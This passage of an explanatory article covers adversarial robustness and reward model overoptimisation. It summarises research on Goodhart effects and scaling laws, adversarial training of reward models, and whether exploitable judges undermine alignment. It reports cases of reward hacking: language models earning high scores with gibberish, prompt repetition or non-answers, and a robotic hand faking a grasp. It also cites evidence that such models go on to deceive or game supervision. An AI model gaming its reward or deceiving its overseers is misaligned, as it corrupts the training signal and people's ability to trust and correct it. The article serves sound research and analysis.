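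The images also became more recognisable. For a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, the search turned noise into pictures that people could identify as a horse, a dog and a deer. Those three classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study. But robustness can improve a great deal before this happens. A network with 43 percent robust accuracy still had regions with participation ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000, and the images in them looked like noise.

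These correlations could have several causes. One is the search itself, which makes any easily fooled network seem to have high-dimensional regions, and the confidence threshold of 0.9 adds to this effect. Ordinary networks are often at least 95 percent confident, whereas robust ones are typically only 60 to 70 percent confident even on photographs they classify correctly. The search therefore has to push an image well beyond a robust network's usual confidence to reach 90 percent, which moves the image farther from the noise. Adversarial training could also have changed both robustness and dimension without either causing the other.

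In some simple cases, a classifier's robustness doesn't follow from the dimension of the region it assigns to a class. In the plane, the positive regions of rules A and B are both two-dimensional half-planes, yet rule A is as robust as possible and rule B is fragile. On the 500-dimensional spheres, the rule that checks a point's distance from the centre assigns a solid 500-dimensional ball to the inner class and is still robust, so high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Salvatore and colleagues may still be right about photographs, where many classes share the same space and ordinary training gives each of them a region that comes close to almost every point in it.

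An experiment could settle more than a comparison of existing networks. If someone trained networks to shrink these regions, without adversarial training, robust accuracy should rise. None of the 18 networks was trained for that purpose. The closest attempt is an earlier one by Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*. They used random noise to generate unlabelled points across a wide area around the training examples, and penalised the network for changing its output steeply there. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, this put the boundary farther from the data than applying the same penalty only to the real examples. The networks also became less confident about images from unfamiliar classes.

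Paknezhad and colleagues filled some of the empty space with extra points and the boundary moved away from the data, which is more direct evidence that empty space contributes to fragility. The result doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because they controlled how steeply the output changed and not how many dimensions each region had. Other penalties on steep or sharply curved outputs moved the boundary about as far without extra points, so filling the empty space is only one way to keep the boundary away from the data.

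## Learned scores used as training targets, 2022 to 2026

Language model developers use classifiers to screen messages and to train other models. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but they can't judge every answer written during training. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training is a search for high scores, even though nobody involved wants to fool the reward model.

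### From preferences to a training target

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). Its training examples are pairs of answers, each labelled with the one that people preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices more probable. The trained model classifies pairs, with its threshold at a score difference of zero, and developers test it by counting how many held-out pairs it classifies correctly.

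The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers and each training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − c·KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If every answer it gives is 20 times as likely as before, KL is about 3. The number c sets the penalty for moving.

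Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to raise the score. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Where quality starts to fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as this search continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels and then optimised a language model against each one.

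The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With the starting score set to zero and d = √KL, the gold score closely followed

d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α controls the early rise and β the later fall. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at about 37 percent of the distance at which its gain falls to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

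Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell later and more slowly. More training pairs also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. Quality peaked at almost the same KL for a language model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model's flaws noticeably sooner.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in quality to extremal Goodhart, because training moved the answers away from those the reward model had learned from. Random error alone would not have made quality decline.

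The "true" quality in this experiment was itself a model's score, so an answer that fooled both models would have counted as good. The two models probably shared some errors because they had the same basic design. The experiment also left out any difference between what people choose and what they really want. In a later paper, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard in one experiment. In another, they attacked the same model and found that it gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

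### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and with KL limited to K, the average gain in quality can be at most

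σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normally distributed values exceeds the average by only about σ·√(2·log n).

Preference data therefore have diminishing returns. Ignoring p, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 17 percent. The KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a gold model with 70 billion weights, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but does not describe the fall that can follow.

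### A fall without unfamiliar inputs

Quality can also fall when the score is at least as accurate on unusual behaviour as on ordinary behaviour. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small artificial worlds, such as grids, in which a program moves from state to state and collects rewards. They describe each way of behaving by how often the program takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the true and proxy rewards are each a direction in it.

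A simple example shows how increasing a proxy can first raise and then lower the true reward. Suppose x can range from −4 to 4 and y from −2 to 2, the true reward is −x + 2y, and the proxy is x + 2y. The angle between the two reward directions is about 53 degrees. Starting from (0, 0), the fastest way to raise the proxy leads to (1, 2), on the upper edge of the rectangle, where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 3. From there, only moving right along the edge raises the proxy, and doing so lowers the true reward. At the corner (4, 2), the proxy reaches 8 and the true reward is back to 0.

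An engineer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ should stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector. In the rectangle this limit is 0.8 × √5, or about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the way to the edge and 1 per unit along it, so training stops at (1, 2), before the true reward falls.

The rule is cautious because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy in the rectangle had been exactly right, stopping would have yielded a reward of 5 instead of 8. Even with the true reward as stated, following the proxy never reaches the best point, (−4, 2), where the true reward is 8.

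Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It also requires a trustworthy bound on the angle θ, because its guarantee fails if the real angle exceeds that bound.

### When more optimisation is useless or harmful

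Whether a high score still indicates quality depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. Each answer's score is its quality plus a random error independent of quality, and a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept answers that are good, for three kinds of error.

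| Threshold | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 0.5) | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 88.1% | 66.1% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 88.1% | 57.1% |

In the last column, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. At a threshold of 2, the three scores look equally good. At a threshold of 11, a bad answer needs an error of at least 11 to pass, while a good one needs at least 10. With normal error, the larger error is tens of thousands of times rarer than the smaller one, so nearly every answer kept is good. With exponential error, it is 7.4 times rarer at any threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't increase the share of good answers. With power-law error, it is only 1.3 times rarer, so the selection is little better than picking answers at random.

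El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors, a score that correlates 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14 percent. For the top 1 percent, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. These figures are only a rough guide. In one of their examples, where very high quality was also fairly common, harm appeared only among the top one in four million. They also constructed a worst case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of quality, but the largest errors are most common among the worst options. In that case, selecting ever higher scores makes average quality fall without limit.

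Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for the KL penalty. If large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets quality rise without limit, but if they are too common, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. Kwa et al. found that large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, but cautioned that distributions with frequent extreme values are common in real-world data, so future rewards may be different.

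### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A measure of quality can stay flat even when quality falls a lot. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. It rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. A separate measure, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, stayed close to zero throughout.

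| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average correctness score | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The correctness score barely changed because the training removed right answers along with wrong ones. The score therefore didn't reflect the harm to anyone who needed an answer.

Much of the damage may have come from a limit on output length. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It had been instructed to put its answer on the last line, so longer texts were cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but a test with a higher limit would settle that. The model still gave about 35 answers, of which 66 percent were right,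 but with so few the true rate could be anywhere from 49 to 79 percent. The results come from a single training run.

This reward was a hand-written formula, so no learned boundary caused the collapse. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent it. A detector that Sahoo and Shenk had designed to catch such problems also failed. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already pushing to its limit.

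### High scores and small steps

Unlike an attack on an image classifier, training against a reward model does not start from a particular input or stop at a threshold.

The same flaw can cause both kinds of failure. Rule B, the tilted line in the plane, puts a large weight on x2, so it misclassifies (0.98, −0.12), a point close to a training example. If a developer used the rule's score, x1 + 10·x2, as a reward, the fastest way to raise it would be to increase x2. Moving ten units in the steepest direction would add about 100 to the score, but only about 1 of that would come from x1, the only input that matters. True quality wouldn't fall in this example; it would fall only if large values of x2 were themselves harmful, as gibberish is in an answer.

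Researchers place very different limits on adversarial image attacks and on searches for high-scoring language model answers. A perturbation budget keeps an image close to a real photograph but allows pixel patterns that no camera would record. A KL limit restricts how much more likely unusual answers can become. Best-of-1,000 sampling, for example, picks from answers that the original language model wrote, so it can exploit only errors that turn up in about a thousand tries. Image attacks find errors that random sampling would almost never reach.

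Reinforcement learning can go much farther. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it pushes answers into regions that were thinly represented in the judge's training data. KL divergence is an imperfect guide to this. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while increasing KL only slightly, and that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n sampling does for a similar gain.

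Small changes to text are also a fairly weak way to attack reward models. Bukharin and colleagues tested a method that replaces words with synonyms. In 13 to 20 percent of cases, it made three leading reward models score an answer above one that human judges considered better. A search that could write entirely new answers succeeded in 79 to 100 percent of cases.

### Adversarial training of reward models

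That freer search is the first half of a form of adversarial training. The difficulty is labelling the answers it finds, because a completely new answer, unlike a slightly altered photograph, doesn't inherit a label. Bukharin and colleagues get around this with a second reward model:

1. They train an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but the second one scores very low.
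2. They keep only the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

Disagreement is a useful label only when it is extreme. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

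The attacks exposed a different flaw in each of the three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to gibberish, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, whereas adversarial images often transfer between networks.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The process took about three times as much computation. It can miss any error that both reward models share, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made results worse.

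A classifier that withstands one attack may still have errors, as many defences for image classifiers showed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the exploits that had appeared during training. Language models still found ways to exploit the retrained model, most of them new, and its accuracy on the test set was about the same as before. Bukharin and colleagues' retrained model likewise scored 84.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 83.3 percent for an ordinary one, so accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to how well a reward model will resist exploitation as a training target.

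*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that better test results did not always mean a more useful reward model. One adversarially trained reward model did worse than the original on held-out data, but an AI judge preferred the language models trained with it, and those models stayed closer to their starting point.

A third approach edits the reward model directly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one written to exploit the score, and found severe failures on some types of exploit. A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of internal features. The method finds the directions in which the features of exploitative answers differ from those of good ones, and removes the part of the weights that lies along those directions. This is like setting rule B's weight on x2 to zero.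 This edit worked better than retraining on the same kind of examples, but it requires examples of the exploits.

### Whether exploitable judges undermine alignment

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that exploitable errors in machine learning systems threaten most plans for making advanced AI follow human intentions. These plans rely on helper models to train or check a main model. If every helper has such errors, rewarding the main model for a high score from a helper will tend to find them. The essay rates the risk as high for reward models and for AI systems that help people supervise other AI, and as lower where the main model only imitates human examples, because it is not being trained to raise a score.

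The essay's main evidence that greater ability won't solve the problem comes from the board game Go, where an attacking program won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of the program KataGo. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent as much computation as KataGo. The essay's subjective estimates were a 20 percent chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society and a 35 percent chance that nobody ever would.

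One reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives. If training begins to exploit an error, the bad answers show up in the next batch that people judge, and the reward model learns from their judgements. On this view, an exploitable reward model only needs more human labels, and larger models seem to need fewer.

The counterargument is that if people have to correct each error separately, they could need an enormous number of labels, and training may exploit the reward model before the corrections arrive. In the October 2026 experiment, new exploits replaced the old ones, which supports this concern, although the retraining happened only once rather than continually.

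Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback could help. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a simulated test in which overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. But training often failed to recover from early mistakes under some methods of choosing each round's starting model.

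The second reply is that the KL penalty keeps the language model near answers that the reward model can judge. The FAR.AI essay notes that developers need this penalty because reward models otherwise give gibberish high scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Limiting KL can therefore prevent much of the decline, but it also limits what the language model can learn. This matters little when training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, but more when developers want it to learn something new.

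Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same curve as in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

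Another reply is that training will exploit reward models, but the result will be a useless product rather than a dangerous one, which companies have every reason to fix. This is plausible for gibberish and missing punctuation, which anyone can see. The argument is weaker for errors that users don't notice, and Wang, Tian and colleagues cite evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive or game their supervision in other ways.

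Fresh feedback also depends on people judging correctly. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The reward model had predicted the judges' approval correctly, so more labels from the same judges would have reinforced the mistake.
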